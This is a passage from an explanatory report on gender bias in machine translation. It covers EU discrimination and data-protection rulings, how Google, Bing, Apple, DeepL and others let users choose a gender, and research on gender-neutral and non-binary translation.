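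Users bring claims under the national laws that put the directive into effect. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove it didn't discriminate. The directive doesn't cover education, employment or the content of media and advertising, though other EU laws cover sex discrimination at work.

All of that is settled law, but applying it to a translation app is an inference because the directive contains nothing about translation. The best argument against a masculine default is that it amounts to indirect discrimination, because the app treats every user alike but women have to correct far more of what it writes about them. The post-editing study would be useful evidence for this.

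The company would probably answer that Italian requires a gender and the English text doesn't specify one. That defence is good if the company has no practical alternative, but weaker if its app already shows both forms for some sentences. It doesn't help when the English text contains "she" and the app still writes a masculine form. A court would also have to decide whether about 20 seconds per sentence is a "particular disadvantage". It is unclear whether the directive covers free apps, because it uses the definition of a service in the EU treaties, which refer to services that people normally pay for.

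Some of the people harmed by a wrong gender would probably have no claim under this directive. An underpaid translator's complaint concerns work, which the directive largely excludes. A physicist whose university page the app translates into the masculine for someone else isn't the app's customer. If a news site published the translation, the exclusion for media content might also apply.

The directive applies even less well to an assistant's default voice. Men and women who buy the same speaker hear the same voice and get the same service, so it's hard to say which customers the company treats less favourably. The usual objection is that the voice reinforces a stereotype about women in general, and the directive doesn't regulate that.

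A chatbot that recommends a lower salary to a user because she says she is a woman comes closer to direct discrimination, though this is also an inference. The company might argue that salary advice is an employment matter, but the chatbot is providing a service and isn't her employer.

### What the "Monsieur" or "Madame" ruling covers

An app could avoid many wrong guesses by asking for the user's gender, and EU law has a clearer precedent on asking. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required every customer to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, that this violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The CNIL rejected the complaint in 2021, and Mousse challenged the decision in court. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU, 2025) ruled on the case, C-394/23, in January.

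The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on certain grounds, one of which is that it needs the data to carry out a contract. The CJEU held that the rail company SNCF Connect doesn't need a customer's title for this, since it can address people with generic, inclusive phrases. SNCF Connect also argued that its night trains have carriages reserved for one gender, but the court replied that this couldn't justify asking everyone for a title, including people who travel by day.

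Another ground is a legitimate interest, such as marketing. The company has to tell customers what the interest is, use only the data it strictly needs, and make sure the customers' rights don't outweigh its interest. According to the CJEU, customers' names seem to be enough for personalised messages, but it left the final assessment to the French court. The CJEU also ruled that a company can't make up for collecting unnecessary data by letting customers object afterwards.

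France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2025), applied the ruling in July. It found that SNCF Connect could have addressed customers in the usual way by making the title optional, and it annulled the CNIL's decision. SNCF Connect told the court that it would stop collecting titles by November 2025.

Under the ruling, a company can't make all its customers state a title just so that it can write to them politely. It can still ask for a title as an optional question, because the ruling concerned data that SNCF Connect collected without valid consent, and consent is a separate legal ground for collecting data under the GDPR.

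Applying this to translation is again inference. A translation app has a better reason than a rail company to ask for the user's gender, because the answer can change the translation. "I got tired" can't be translated correctly into Hindi without it. But most sentences don't need this information, so the reasoning about night trains suggests that an app shouldn't demand it from everyone at sign-up. It could ask when a sentence requires a gendered form and let the user decline. It could also show both forms and record nothing, which would make it hard to argue that the company needs the data at all.

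An app that guesses gender from a voice may face similar limits. If it links the guess to an identifiable user, it is probably processing personal data about gender, even though the user never filled in a form. The rail ruling didn't address such guesses, but it confirmed that the equal-treatment directive covers discrimination arising from a change of gender identity. That could matter to a trans user whom the software repeatedly misgenders.

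The ruling doesn't help users against a masculine default. An app that uses *nato* for everyone doesn't need to collect information about gender, so the limits on collecting it don't apply. They don't apply to an assistant's voice either, because the voice isn't information about the user.

Users may have a stronger claim if an app has stored the wrong gender for them, because the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Agence Europe's *Rectification of gender identity data cannot be made conditional on proof* reports on a March 2025 judgment in a Hungarian case, C-247/23, in which the court held that a member state can't require evidence of surgery before correcting someone's recorded gender. The court didn't rule on what companies can require, but it would be odd if a chatbot company could demand more proof than a state.

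Neither the French case nor the Hungarian one concerned a translation default or an assistant's voice, so they don't settle how a claim about either would end. A national court may have heard such a claim without attracting much attention.

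## How translation apps let users choose the gender

Some translation apps now let users choose the gender when the source text doesn't specify it. They show a feminine and a masculine version together, let the user switch the gender of single words, or ask a question such as "Who is the doctor?" All of these designs need software that can tell when the source text leaves a gender open and change the gender without changing anything else.

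### Google's 2018 system

Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine versions of some translations in December 2018. The first release covered single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English. Google Research described a three-step process for the Turkish sentences.

A classifier first checks whether the Turkish query mentions a person without giving a gender. Turkish often leaves the pronoun out, so searching for a list of pronouns isn't enough. *Biliyor mu?*, for example, has no pronoun and can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained a neural network on thousands of examples that human raters had labeled as gender-neutral or not. The company estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries could have both a feminine and a masculine translation.

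For those queries, the translation model produces two versions. The software puts a marker in front of the Turkish sentence to specify the gender, so *O bir doktor* becomes "He is a doctor" with one marker and "She is a doctor" with the other. To train the model to follow the markers, Google divided its training sentences into those with masculine words, feminine words and neither.

In the last step, the app compares the two versions. It shows both only if one is masculine, the other is feminine and they are otherwise identical. If not, the user sees a single default translation, in whichever gender the model produced.

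The check was this strict because differences in wording could add a bias of their own, for example if the model returned "He is a brilliant doctor" and "She is a good doctor" for the same Turkish sentence. But harmless differences were common too, because the model wrote each version separately and had learned the two genders from different sentences. Even "He is a good doctor" and "She's a good doctor" would fail the check. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, reported that mismatches like these left up to 40% of eligible queries with only one translation. The classifier also made it harder to add languages, because each new source language needed its own classifier and a lot of data to train it.

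### Google's 2020 system

The replacement system first produces Google Translate's usual translation, such as "She is a nurse" from Finnish, then checks whether it contains a gender that the source didn't state. If it does, a second model called a rewriter changes the sentence to "He is a nurse". The system then checks that only the gender has changed. Because the second version is made from the first, the two are much less likely to differ in anything else. The system also doesn't need a separate classifier for Finnish.

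To train the rewriter, Google needed millions of sentence pairs that differed only in gender. No such collection existed, so Google made one from ordinary English text by swapping the pronouns. Swapping is hard because "her" can become either "him" or "his". For "I met her and her sister", the candidates include "I met him and his sister" and "I met his and him sister". A language model trained on millions of English sentences picked the most natural candidate. According to Johnson, the finished rewriter produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

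Google measured the improvement as "bias reduction", the relative drop in how often the app chose a gender that the source text didn't specify. An app that went from doing this 90% of the time to 45% would score 50%. For Turkish to English, the 2018 system scored 60% and the new one scored 95%. New systems for translating Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English scored at least 90%. The 2018 score fits the admission that up to 40% of eligible queries got only one translation, so a score of 95% suggests that the new rewriter missed only about one eligible Turkish query in twenty. When the app did show two versions, they were appropriate 97% of the time.

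These figures come from Google and cover translation into English, the easier direction. Changing a person's gender in English usually means changing a pronoun or two, while in Spanish it may require a new article, noun and adjective. Google launched gender choices for English-to-Spanish sentences at the same time, using an extended version of its older three-step approach.

### Rewriting in Bing

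Microsoft applied rewriting to the harder direction in March 2023, when Bing began offering feminine and masculine versions of translations from English into Spanish, French and Italian. Microsoft's *Bing's gendered translations tackle bias in translation* (2023) explains the process with the sentence "The lawyer met her driver at the hotel lobby." A program that works out which words refer to the same person connects "her" to the lawyer, so the lawyer is a woman and only the driver's gender is unspecified.

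The system then takes the normal translation and generates several candidates with different gendered forms. It uses grammar rules to remove candidates whose words don't agree. If more than one remains, the translation model scores each as a translation of the English sentence, and the highest-scoring one becomes the alternative. For "Let's get our lawyer's opinion on this issue", Microsoft's *Bing Search* shows two labelled Spanish results, one with *nuestra abogada* and one with *nuestro abogado*.

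Two versions are enough when the sentence leaves one person's gender open. They often aren't enough for two people.

### A separate choice for each person

The four Spanish translations of "The secretary was angry with the boss" show why.

| Secretary | Boss | Spanish translation |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | *El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe* |
| Man | Woman | *El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa* |
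| Woman | Man | *La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe* |
| Woman | Woman | *La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa* |

An app that offers an all-masculine and an all-feminine version covers only the first and last rows. A user who means a female secretary and a male boss can't get the right translation from either version. With three people, the two versions cover only two of eight combinations.

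Garg and colleagues developed the method behind Apple's solution. It produces one translation with both forms wherever the gender matters:

(*El secretario* / *La secretaria*) *estaba* (*enojado* / *enojada*) *con* (*el jefe* / *la jefa*)

Choosing freely at each of the three places would give 2³ = 8 sentences, four of them ungrammatical, such as *El secretario estaba enojada con el jefe*. The model therefore also links each pair of forms to an English word, the first two pairs to "secretary" and the last to "boss". A single choice about the secretary then changes both the noun and the adjective, which leaves only the four grammatical sentences.

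The researchers set three conditions for a good result:

- The app shouldn't offer a choice when the sentence already gives the gender, as in "She is a boss".
- All the words that describe one person must agree.
- The versions must differ only in gender, not in wording or formality.

Under their rules, a name doesn't establish a person's gender, so "Maria is a doctor" would leave the doctor's gender open. This may puzzle users, but it avoids guessing from a name.

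When the model reaches a gendered phrase, it writes a start marker, the masculine form, a divider, the feminine form and an end marker. Training also adjusts one of the model's attention components so that it points to the right English word when the model writes the divider. The model produces both forms in one pass, so the user doesn't have to wait for a second translation or a rewriter.

The main difficulty was finding enough training examples. The team had about 50,000 suitable sentence pairs for each of five languages. To get more, it built a program that adds gender choices to ordinary human translations. The program finds the people whose gender the English doesn't specify, makes an all-masculine and an all-feminine copy of the translation, and combines the copies. It may change only gendered forms, so the rest of the wording stays the same. A Spanish model trained with the 50,000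 pairs alone offered alternatives for 77% of the sentences that needed them, which rose to 92% with the enlarged data.

Some test sentences mentioned one to three people of unknown gender. In others, the context made the gender clear, so a system that always offered a choice would do badly. The quality gap in the table is the difference between the BLEU scores for the masculine and feminine versions. The "before" figure comes from an ordinary model that gives one translation.

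| From English into | Share of offers that were needed | Share of needed offers made | Quality gap, before / after | Forms linked to the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 10.4 / 1.0 | 92.5% |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 12.5 / 1.1 | 94.2% |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 8.1 / 0.8 | 92.5% |
| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 8.6 / 0.8 | 94.2% |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 11.6 / 3.2 | 94.6% |
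| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 5.3 / 1.5 | 91.0% |

The feminine versions became almost as good as the masculine ones in most languages, and general translation quality hardly fell. BLEU scores stayed the same for German and Spanish and dropped by 0.3 to 0.7 points for the others. Italian did well even though the original 50,000-pair sets included no Italian examples.

The model is weaker at linking paired forms to the right word, and in Spanish it got 7.5% of these links wrong. For example, if it linked *enojado/enojada* to the boss, choosing a female secretary and a male boss would produce *La secretaria estaba enojado con el jefe*.

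Among Spanish sentences where the model rightly offered alternatives, 62% of its paired forms matched those in the human translation. When the data-building program worked from the human translation itself, 88% matched, so much of the model's shortfall probably comes from different wording. For example, a model that writes *enfadado* for "angry" where the human wrote *enojado* can fail to match without making a mistake.

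Garg and colleagues also compared the program that prepares Apple's training data with a rewriter that Microsoft researchers had built for the same task. Microsoft's rewrites were right 91% to 97% of the time, but it made only 27% to 50% of the rewrites it should have made. Apple's program made 59% to 79% of them, and its rewrites were right 79% to 96% of the time. Apple's scored higher in Spanish, French and Italian on a combined measure that gives extra weight to avoiding wrong rewrites. The comparison used translations written by people and did not test the phone app.

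Apple had already put the underlying method into its Translate app with iOS 17. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, users tap a light-coloured word to choose a feminine or masculine translation, and can turn the feature off. MacStories' *Is Apple's Translate App Still Getting Lost in Translation?* welcomed the feature as a workaround for sentences in which the software can't determine which gender to use.

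The guide also states that the app defaults to the gender-neutral form when the user hasn't specified a gender. That can work for a word such as *estudiante*, but not for "nurse", which in Spanish is either *enfermera* or *enfermero*. A user who never taps the word may therefore send a translation with a gender they didn't choose.

### Asking a question

Fairslator takes the output of another company's translation app and asks the user about anything the app had to guess. For a sentence about a doctor, it asks "Who is the doctor? A man or a woman?" and rewrites the translation to fit the answer. It can also switch between forms of address, for example between the informal and formal German words for "you".

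Fairslator's *Google Translate versus gender bias* argues that asking the user a question is clearer than Google's labels. If a user translates "How do you like your new doctor?" and sees versions marked "feminine" and "masculine", the labels could refer to the doctor, the person addressed or the speaker. Someone who can't read the translation can't tell which. A question that repeats the English word "doctor" removes the doubt, and "man" and "woman" are more familiar terms than "masculine" and "feminine".

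This point about the design is persuasive, even from a competitor. The article's claim that Fairslator handles complex sentences better has less support. It gives one sentence to try, about a nurse who keeps trying to save a patient after the doctor has given up, and its author acknowledges that he hasn't done a full comparison.

Fairslator uses hand-written rules, so it doesn't need millions of training examples as Google does, but someone has to write the rules for every language pair. It currently works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. In *The past and future of Fairslator* (2026), its creator, Měchura, calls the present version a proof of concept and says he will rebuild it from scratch as open-source software, with backing from the University of Vienna.

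The new version will process a text in three stages:

1. It analyses the source and the translation, works out which words refer to the same person, and matches the words across the two languages.
2. It searches for patterns that usually mean the translator made an arbitrary choice, then prepares a question and possible rewrites.
3. It changes the translation according to the user's answers.

Other people will be able to add modules for their own languages, and developers will be able to hand some of the work to a language model. The plan also includes rewrites that professional editors can accept or reject with one click. If these worked reliably, one answer about the writer could replace the eight corrections in the Italian biography. The plan doesn't yet include test results.

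DeepL, a German translation company, brought the same idea to a larger product. The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025) reported the launch of Clarify, which asks users about gender and words with several meanings, among other things. In DeepL's *How we made Clarify*, staff recall that users had often given feedback about gender, and that many of the sample questions their language experts collected were about it.

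They also report that early prototypes took 20 seconds to come up with questions, which the team cut to about two. A long document can raise so many questions about names, dates and idioms that the user feels overwhelmed, so Clarify groups them. If a contract mentions the same lawyer 15 times, grouping spares the user from answering 15 questions about the lawyer's gender. But grouping can go wrong if the contract has two lawyers and the software treats them as one.

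### Setting the gender in advance

An app can also let users specify gender before it translates. Kagi, a search company, lets users of its translator set the gender of the speaker and of the person addressed, and save these settings to load automatically next time. This suits the Hebrew and Hindi sentences about "I" and "you", because a user's own gender doesn't change from one message to the next. It's less useful for a text about a doctor, though Kagi also has a box for describing the context.

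According to Microsoft's *Translate (2025-10-01-preview)*, software developers can request "female", "male" or "neutral" for a whole translation. The accompanying table shows that this setting overrides the gender in the source, so English text about a woman is expected to become masculine if the developer has requested "male". An online shop that used the setting to address a male customer correctly could therefore turn the female designer in a product description into a man. The setting also can't produce a female secretary and a male boss in the same translation.

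According to the documentation, the gender is "random" without the setting when the target language has no neutral term. In one of its sample replies, the doctor in an English sentence becomes a woman in Spanish (*la médica*) and a man in German (*der Arzt*).

Microsoft made the setting generally available in June 2026, but only for translation by large language models, according to its *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026). Users of an app built on the service can choose the gender only if the app's developer adds a control for it.

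### What the products cover now

The table lists the features that offer the user a gender while translating. It leaves out settings made in advance.

| Feature | Languages | Text | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, paired versions | Words: English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Sentences: English into Spanish; Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English | Words, short phrases and sentences | Browsers, according to Google in 2024; no device limit given in 2026 |
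| Bing, paired versions | English into Spanish, French and Italian | Words and sentences | Bing Search and Bing Translator |
| Apple Translate, switchable words | English into Spanish, French and Portuguese | Words and phrases | Translate app on iPhone |
| DeepL Clarify, questions | Between English and German | Whole texts | DeepL Translator, with a Pro subscription |
| Fairslator, questions | English into German, French, Czech and Irish | Sentences | Its website |

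The languages listed for Google come from its 2018 and 2020 announcements. As of June 2026, Google's help page names none and says only that more are coming. It also says that the app may show only one gender where several are possible, with a message that gender-specific translations are limited. Users can't save just one of the two versions or suggest a correction to either. An April 2024 copy of the page, *Get gendered translations*, said the feature was for browsers such as Chrome and Firefox. Google has since removed that line, which may mean that the phone app now has the feature too, but the current page doesn't confirm this.

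Google added another kind of alternative in February 2026, using its Gemini language model to offer translations that differ in tone and idiom. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) describes different ways to convey "It's raining cats and dogs", with advice on when each is suitable. The announcement covers informal and formal language and regional expressions but doesn't mention gender. An "ask" button lets users ask follow-up questions about a translation, so they could presumably request a feminine version, but they would need to know that the first version was masculine. The feature launched in the Android and iOS apps in the US and India, with a web version to follow.

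Bing's coverage does not seem to have changed since the 2023 announcement, which was still the only post tagged "gender" on Microsoft's translation blog in October 2026.

It is less certain whether DeepL still offers Clarify. The product page, *Clarify*, still listed it for English and German in May 2026, but in July it was missing from *Features*, the list of features in DeepL's help centre. DeepL may have withdrawn or renamed it, or may not have written a help article for it.

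DeepL users have other tools, though none made specifically for choosing gender. In DeepL's translator, they can click on a word and pick a replacement in 30 languages. The list mixes alternatives of every kind without gender labels, so users have to recognise the feminine form themselves. Changing a word can also undo corrections later in the text, and the tool doesn't work on translated files.

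DeepL's paying customers can write style rules in plain language. DeepL's *Ensure consistent tone and style for your brand* lists inclusive language among the ready-made rules, which exist for eight languages. DeepL's *About style rules* lists 32 languages, including Hebrew and Arabic, for rules that users write themselves. A woman could try a rule such as "The writer is a woman", but DeepL presents the feature as a way to keep a company's style consistent and doesn't promise that it will correct every gendered ending.

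The gender choices in the table aren't available for Hindi, Arabic or Hebrew, where apps are especially likely to guess the user's gender wrong. They also aren't available for pairs such as German and French, where pivot translation can lose a gender given in the source text. Coverage is best for short English texts translated into a few large European languages.

### Is it worth asking the user?

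The case for asking is that users often know the right gender when no model can work it out from the text, as with "I am your new doctor". Offering a choice also shows users that the translation depends on gender. The woman who can't read Italian would learn, before publishing her biography, that the translation had to specify her gender.

People who just want to read a menu or ask for directions won't welcome the extra effort of answering questions about gender, but most of them wouldn't get any. Google estimates that about nine in ten Turkish queries have no gender to choose. Longer texts about people are harder, and the number of questions depends on whether the app asks before or after translating. For the English sentences that Rescigno and colleagues annotated, an app that asked whenever the English left a gender open would ask 909 questions. If it translated first and asked only about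 the genders it had added, it would ask 250, and fewer still if it grouped references to the same person.

The effort of choosing a gender should also be weighed against the effort it saves. One tap or short answer probably takes less time than the 19 seconds or so per sentence that a feminine version added in the post-editing experiment, and men would share the work because they would get the same question. Google and Apple have published figures on how well their software detects when a gender is left open and rewrites the sentence, and DeepL has published figures on how quickly its questions appear. Those accounts don't include figures on how often users then pick the right version, which matters most for someone who can't read the translation.

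Offering a choice of gender also helps only the users who make one. Many voice assistant users never change the default voice, and translation users may likewise copy the first version they see. Google puts its labels in alphabetical order, so in English the feminine version comes first. This avoids favouring the masculine, but a hurried user who needs the masculine form could copy the wrong one. Apple's design takes up less space than two full translations, but someone who overlooks the light-coloured word won't see the alternative. For a biography or a job application, where a wrong gender does real damage, a question that the user has to answer or skip seems better than either design.

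Live translation moves too quickly for the app to ask about gender in each sentence. Google's version runs about two seconds behind the speaker, and pausing to ask whether "my boss" is a man would disrupt the conversation. The listener would already have heard the sentence before a choice appeared on the screen. Apple's guide describes gender choices for text in the Translate app but none for live translation through AirPods.

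This objection applies strongly to people the speakers mention, but much less to the speakers themselves. Before the conversation starts, the app could ask both speakers how they want to be addressed, as Kagi's settings do for text, and use the answers throughout. A correction tool such as IIT Indore's could then follow what the speaker had stated instead of analysing her voice. The app would still have to guess the boss's gender or use a form that doesn't show it.

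The last objection is that nearly all these choices have only two options. Google Research said in 2018 that it planned to address non-binary gender, and Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* lists gender-neutral forms and non-binary identities as work still to do. Neither *médico* nor *médica* is right for a non-binary doctor. The choice also doesn't help someone translating a job advertisement, where the person described could be of any gender, or a user who doesn't know the doctor's gender and would have to guess, as the app did. In all three cases, the user needs a translation that doesn't mark the person as a man or a woman.

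## Translating without marking anyone as a man or a woman

A job advertisement for a doctor and a news story about a non-binary doctor both need a gender-neutral translation, but for different reasons. The advertisement should leave the gender open because nobody knows yet who will get the job. The doctor in the news story has a known gender that is neither male nor female, and the translation should convey this if the original does.

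English uses "they" both for a person of any gender and for a specific person whose pronoun is "they", so the two uses are easy to confuse. In "If a patient is late, they should call", "they" means any patient, while in "Cal is late because they missed the bus", it may be Cal's own pronoun. Avoiding gendered words works for the patient. For Cal, it prevents misgendering but can also hide that Cal is non-binary, so a new pronoun or word ending may be better. The translation scholar Ártemis López calls the first approach indirect non-binary language and the second direct non-binary language.

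### Rewording, new pronouns and new endings

| Technique | Gendered wording | Wording without a gender |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Italian *i pensionati*, "the pensioners" | *chi percepisce una pensione*, "those who receive a pension" |
| Collective noun | German *die Lehrer*, "the teachers" | *das Lehrpersonal*, "the teaching staff" |
| Adjective with a single form | Spanish *musculoso* or *musculosa*, "muscular" | *fuerte*, "strong" |
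| Existing pronoun | English "he" or "she" | "they" |
| New pronoun | German *er* or *sie* | *dey* |
| New ending | German *Student* or *Studentin* | *Student\*in* |

The star in the last row is the German gender star, which goes before the feminine ending to show that the word includes people of every gender. Some writers use a colon or an underscore instead. In Italian, the letter ə (schwa) can replace the final vowel, so *ragazzo* ("boy") and *ragazza* ("girl") become *ragazzə*.

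Rewording a sentence to remove gender takes only ordinary words, but there is rarely one obvious way to do it. To build the mGeNTE test set for *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had three professional translators per language remove the gender from the same 200 sentences. The translators chose identical wording in only 9% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish and 15% in Greek. A program therefore can't score a neutral translation simply by comparing it with a single correct answer.

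Rewording can also remove a gender that the source states. One of the 200 sentences says that "we women" suffer most in war zones, and one German version has only *wir* ("we"). The exercise required this, but an app that did it unasked would lose part of the meaning.

Translating into English is easier because "they" works for most sentences about a person of unknown gender. *Translate With Care* (2025), which tests translation from genderless languages, translates those languages' neutral pronouns as "one" instead. This is accurate but stiff, and few English speakers would say "one is a doctor" about someone they had met.

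### New pronouns in commercial apps

Some English speakers use newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ey". *What about em?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) tested how translation apps handle them. It put eight sets of pronouns into simple sentences, such as "Olivia lost the game, so xe was sad", and harder ones adapted from Stanovsky and colleagues' test. Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translated the 164 sentences into Danish, French, German and Italian, and Google Translate and Bing also translated them into Persian. Native speakers checked the results.

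The apps copied the pronouns "xe" and "ey" unchanged in about 58% of cases and translated them in about 37%. When they translated one, they used a masculine or feminine pronoun 56% of the time. Some translations made no sense. In a German translation of "Olivia found eir ring", Olivia found *einen Eir-Ring*, as if "Eir" were a kind of ring.

The apps handled "they" better, but still not well. When they replaced it with an existing singular pronoun, that pronoun was neutral 65% of the time. Only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical. When translating into English, the apps turned the neutral Danish pronoun *hen* into "he" about 72% of the time and never into "they".

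These results describe software that is now several years old, but the accompanying survey is less dated. Lauscher and colleagues asked 44 people, recruited largely through queer organisations, how an app should translate their own or their friends' pronouns. The most popular answer was a matching pronoun in the other language, but many preferred to avoid pronouns altogether. German speakers who translated "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy" repeated Liam's name, wrote *die Person* ("the person"), used *dey* or left the pronoun out.

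Some participants used "they" in English but only a gendered pronoun, such as *er* ("he"), in their own language, so an app can't work out a person's German pronoun from their English one. Lauscher and colleagues recommend letting users set the pronoun where possible, and otherwise choosing wording that is unlikely to misgender them. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes language models as still less accurate with neutral and new pronouns than with "he" and "she", because those pronouns are much rarer in the training text.

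### Twenty-one systems and one adjective

A system can produce a gender-neutral translation by chance. Spanish *fuerte* ("strong") has the same form for men and women, so using it avoids marking gender automatically. To distinguish chance from a response to the source text, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, compared pairs of short dialogues that differ only in whether the English gives the gender of the person an adjective describes.

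In one kind of pair, the first version identifies the speaker of "I'm stubborn" as a man or a woman, and the second never gives the speaker's gender. In the other kind, the speaker is "he" or "she" in the first version and "they" in the second. If a system is sensitive to the missing gender, its share of neutral adjectives should be higher in the second version of each pair.

The 21 systems, which included commercial apps and language models, had translated the dialogues into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic for a 2024 competition. Even when the English gave the gender, an average of 39% of the Spanish adjectives and 19% of the Czech and Icelandic ones were neutral, mostly because they had only one form. When "I" or "you" left the gender open, no system's share of neutral adjectives changed by more than three percentage points. The systems usually used more masculine forms instead.

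"They" made a difference in only five cases, none of them in Spanish.

| System and language | Neutral share with "he" or "she" | Rise with "they" | Main technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Icelandic | 22% | 18 points | Masculine and feminine endings shown together |
| Aya23, Icelandic | 30% | 8 points | Neuter endings and rewording |
| CUNI-GA, Czech | 20% | 8 points | Adjectives with a single form |
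| ONLINE-W, Czech | 19% | 7 points | Adjectives with a single form |
| Unbabel-Tower, Czech | 19% | 7 points | Adjectives with a single form |

The smaller rises, of 7 or 8 points, amount to only about 13 or 14 of the 176 sentences with "they". Claude's larger rise came entirely from adjectives with an optional ending in brackets, while its use of the other techniques fell by about four points. Counting these adjectives as "neutral" takes a generous definition, because they offer a masculine and a feminine form, like *o/a* in Spanish. They suit a reader who doesn't want to know the speaker's gender, but both forms are wrong for a non-binary speaker.

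Stereotypes affected the endings but not the choice of adjective. When the speaker talked "gently" or "brusquely", some systems switched between feminine and masculine forms, but the share of neutral forms barely changed. Dawkins and colleagues infer that the systems choose an adjective first and then its gender. If so, a system that has chosen *musculoso* won't replace it with the gender-neutral *fuerte*.

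Later models could do better, but only if the user knew to ask. In the researchers' examples, Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT gave masculine forms when simply asked to translate. They offered masculine and feminine versions when told to consider gender, and neutral ones only after being reminded that gender isn't binary.

### Recognising the need for neutrality

The mGeNTE test set contains longer and more natural sentences from debates in the European Parliament. For each of four languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek), it has 750 English sentences that state a gender and 750 that leave it open. Savoldi and colleagues gave five open language models four worked examples and instructions to label each sentence "gendered" or "neutral" before translating it accordingly. The most detailed instructions were to use neutral synonyms, collective nouns and rewording, and to avoid new endings and paired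 forms.

The models labelled the sentences well, with average scores from 0.88 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They did much worse at translating the sentences that needed neutrality. They often gave neutral translations for fewer than half of the sentences they had labelled "neutral". The main exceptions were Qwen 2.5, the best model overall, in Spanish and German, and Phi 4 in German. Italian and Greek had the lowest rates of neutral translation. Larger models generally did better.

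This test is demanding because a single gendered word makes the whole translation count as gendered. GPT-4o scored the translations, and its scores matched human judgements 92% of the time in a check of 1,000 translations.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the input contributed to Qwen's output. The model seemed to choose labels based on whether words such as "he" and "she" were present. The neutral examples and the instructions contributed most to the translations. The label "neutral" contributed about as much to wrongly gendered translations as to correct ones, so writing it did little to make the translation that followed neutral.

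Better instructions help, so one option is to give the model a procedure to follow. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) includes one for translating English into Polish. The model first states the text's genre and which inclusive forms suit it, then translates. Next it replaces any wording that leaves people out, and finally it changes the adjectives, verbs and pronouns to agree with the new wording. The last step is essential in Polish because a masculine verb would still mark the person as a man, even with a neutral noun.

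### From Italian to German

Public offices in South Tyrol, a bilingual region of Italy, regularly translate between Italian and German. For the June 2026 EAMT workshop, Di Natale and colleagues took 272 Italian sentences from administrative and legal texts and used one of 12 gender-inclusive techniques to write one word or phrase in each. They then asked two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, to translate the sentences into gender-inclusive German. V3 answers directly, while R1 first writes out a chain of reasoning.

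For some of the techniques, the table shows how often the German version of that word or phrase included everyone. The last row covers all 272 sentences, and each other row covers 20 to 30.

| Italian wording | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both genders in full (*il lavoratore o la lavoratrice*) | 50% | 75% |
| Word with a single form (*paziente*, "patient") | 37% | 80% |
| Collective noun (*cittadinanza*, "citizenry") | 80% | 84% |
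| New ending with ə (*lavoratorə*) | 43% | 83% |
| New ending with a star (*lavorator\**) | 70% | 90% |
| All 12 techniques | 51% | 75% |

V3 had trouble with Italian words that have a single form for men and women, because German often has no equivalent. It translated *la guida*, a guide of either gender, as the masculine *der Führer*. R1 departed from the Italian structure more often. It translated "the male or female sole auditor" as *die revisionsführende Person*, "the person conducting the audit", while V3 kept both genders.

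Reasoning didn't help the models stay consistent. When either model translated the tested word neutrally, the rest of the sentence was also neutral only about 86% of the time, so roughly 64% of R1's sentences and 44% of V3's were fully neutral. Di Natale and colleagues used a strict standard, though. They counted *Bürgerservice* ("citizens' service") as masculine because it contains the masculine noun *Bürger*, but many German readers would see only the name of an office.

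### A non-binary character in a novel

Administrative texts mostly call for the first aim, leaving gender open, but fiction can test the second. In a paper at the same workshop, Lardelli studied Italian translations of extracts from the German novel *Schwindel*, whose character Delia uses the pronoun *dey*. Twelve translation students in Padua each drafted a translation of one extract with a translation app and another with a chatbot. Ten chose DeepL as their app, so the app results mostly describe one product.

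The apps had no consistent way to handle Delia. In 34% of the 192 places that Lardelli checked, they left out the pronoun, which is normal in Italian and avoids marking gender. But the apps still made Delia a girl by translating "since they were a child" as *fin da quando era bambina*, which uses the feminine word for "child". Of all the forms, 29% were feminine and 11% masculine, and sometimes both appeared in the same extract. In one sentence, most of the drafts kept the German pronoun and capitalized it as "Dey", as if it were a name.

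The chatbots made more attempts to avoid gender, and all but one of the students had asked them for inclusive language. About 14% of the 225 forms used ə or an asterisk, and others repeated Delia's name or used phrases such as *persona che fumava*, "person who smoked". Even so, 33% were feminine and none were masculine. Results were worst for object pronouns, as in "Ava kissed them", which the chatbots translated with the Italian for "her" in nearly two thirds of cases.

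Lardelli suggests that the women's names and the love scene between Delia and Ava led the chatbots to assume both were women. That is plausible, but the German extract also contains an *ihr* ("her") that seems to refer to Delia, which may have contributed to the mistake. The chatbots also got some of the new forms wrong. One wrote *fumator\*a*, which adds a star but keeps the feminine ending. Another changed *amanti* ("lovers") to *amantə*, although *amanti* already covers everyone.

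### What Dutch viewers thought

Dutch has no settled equivalent of the English "they" for a non-binary person. Netflix's translators used both *die* (ordinarily "that" or "who") and *hen* (ordinarily "them") for Cal, a non-binary student in the series *Sex Education*. ModernMT, a machine translation system, translated all 19 instances of the subject pronoun "they" as the plural *ze* with plural verbs, so its Dutch referred to Cal as several people.

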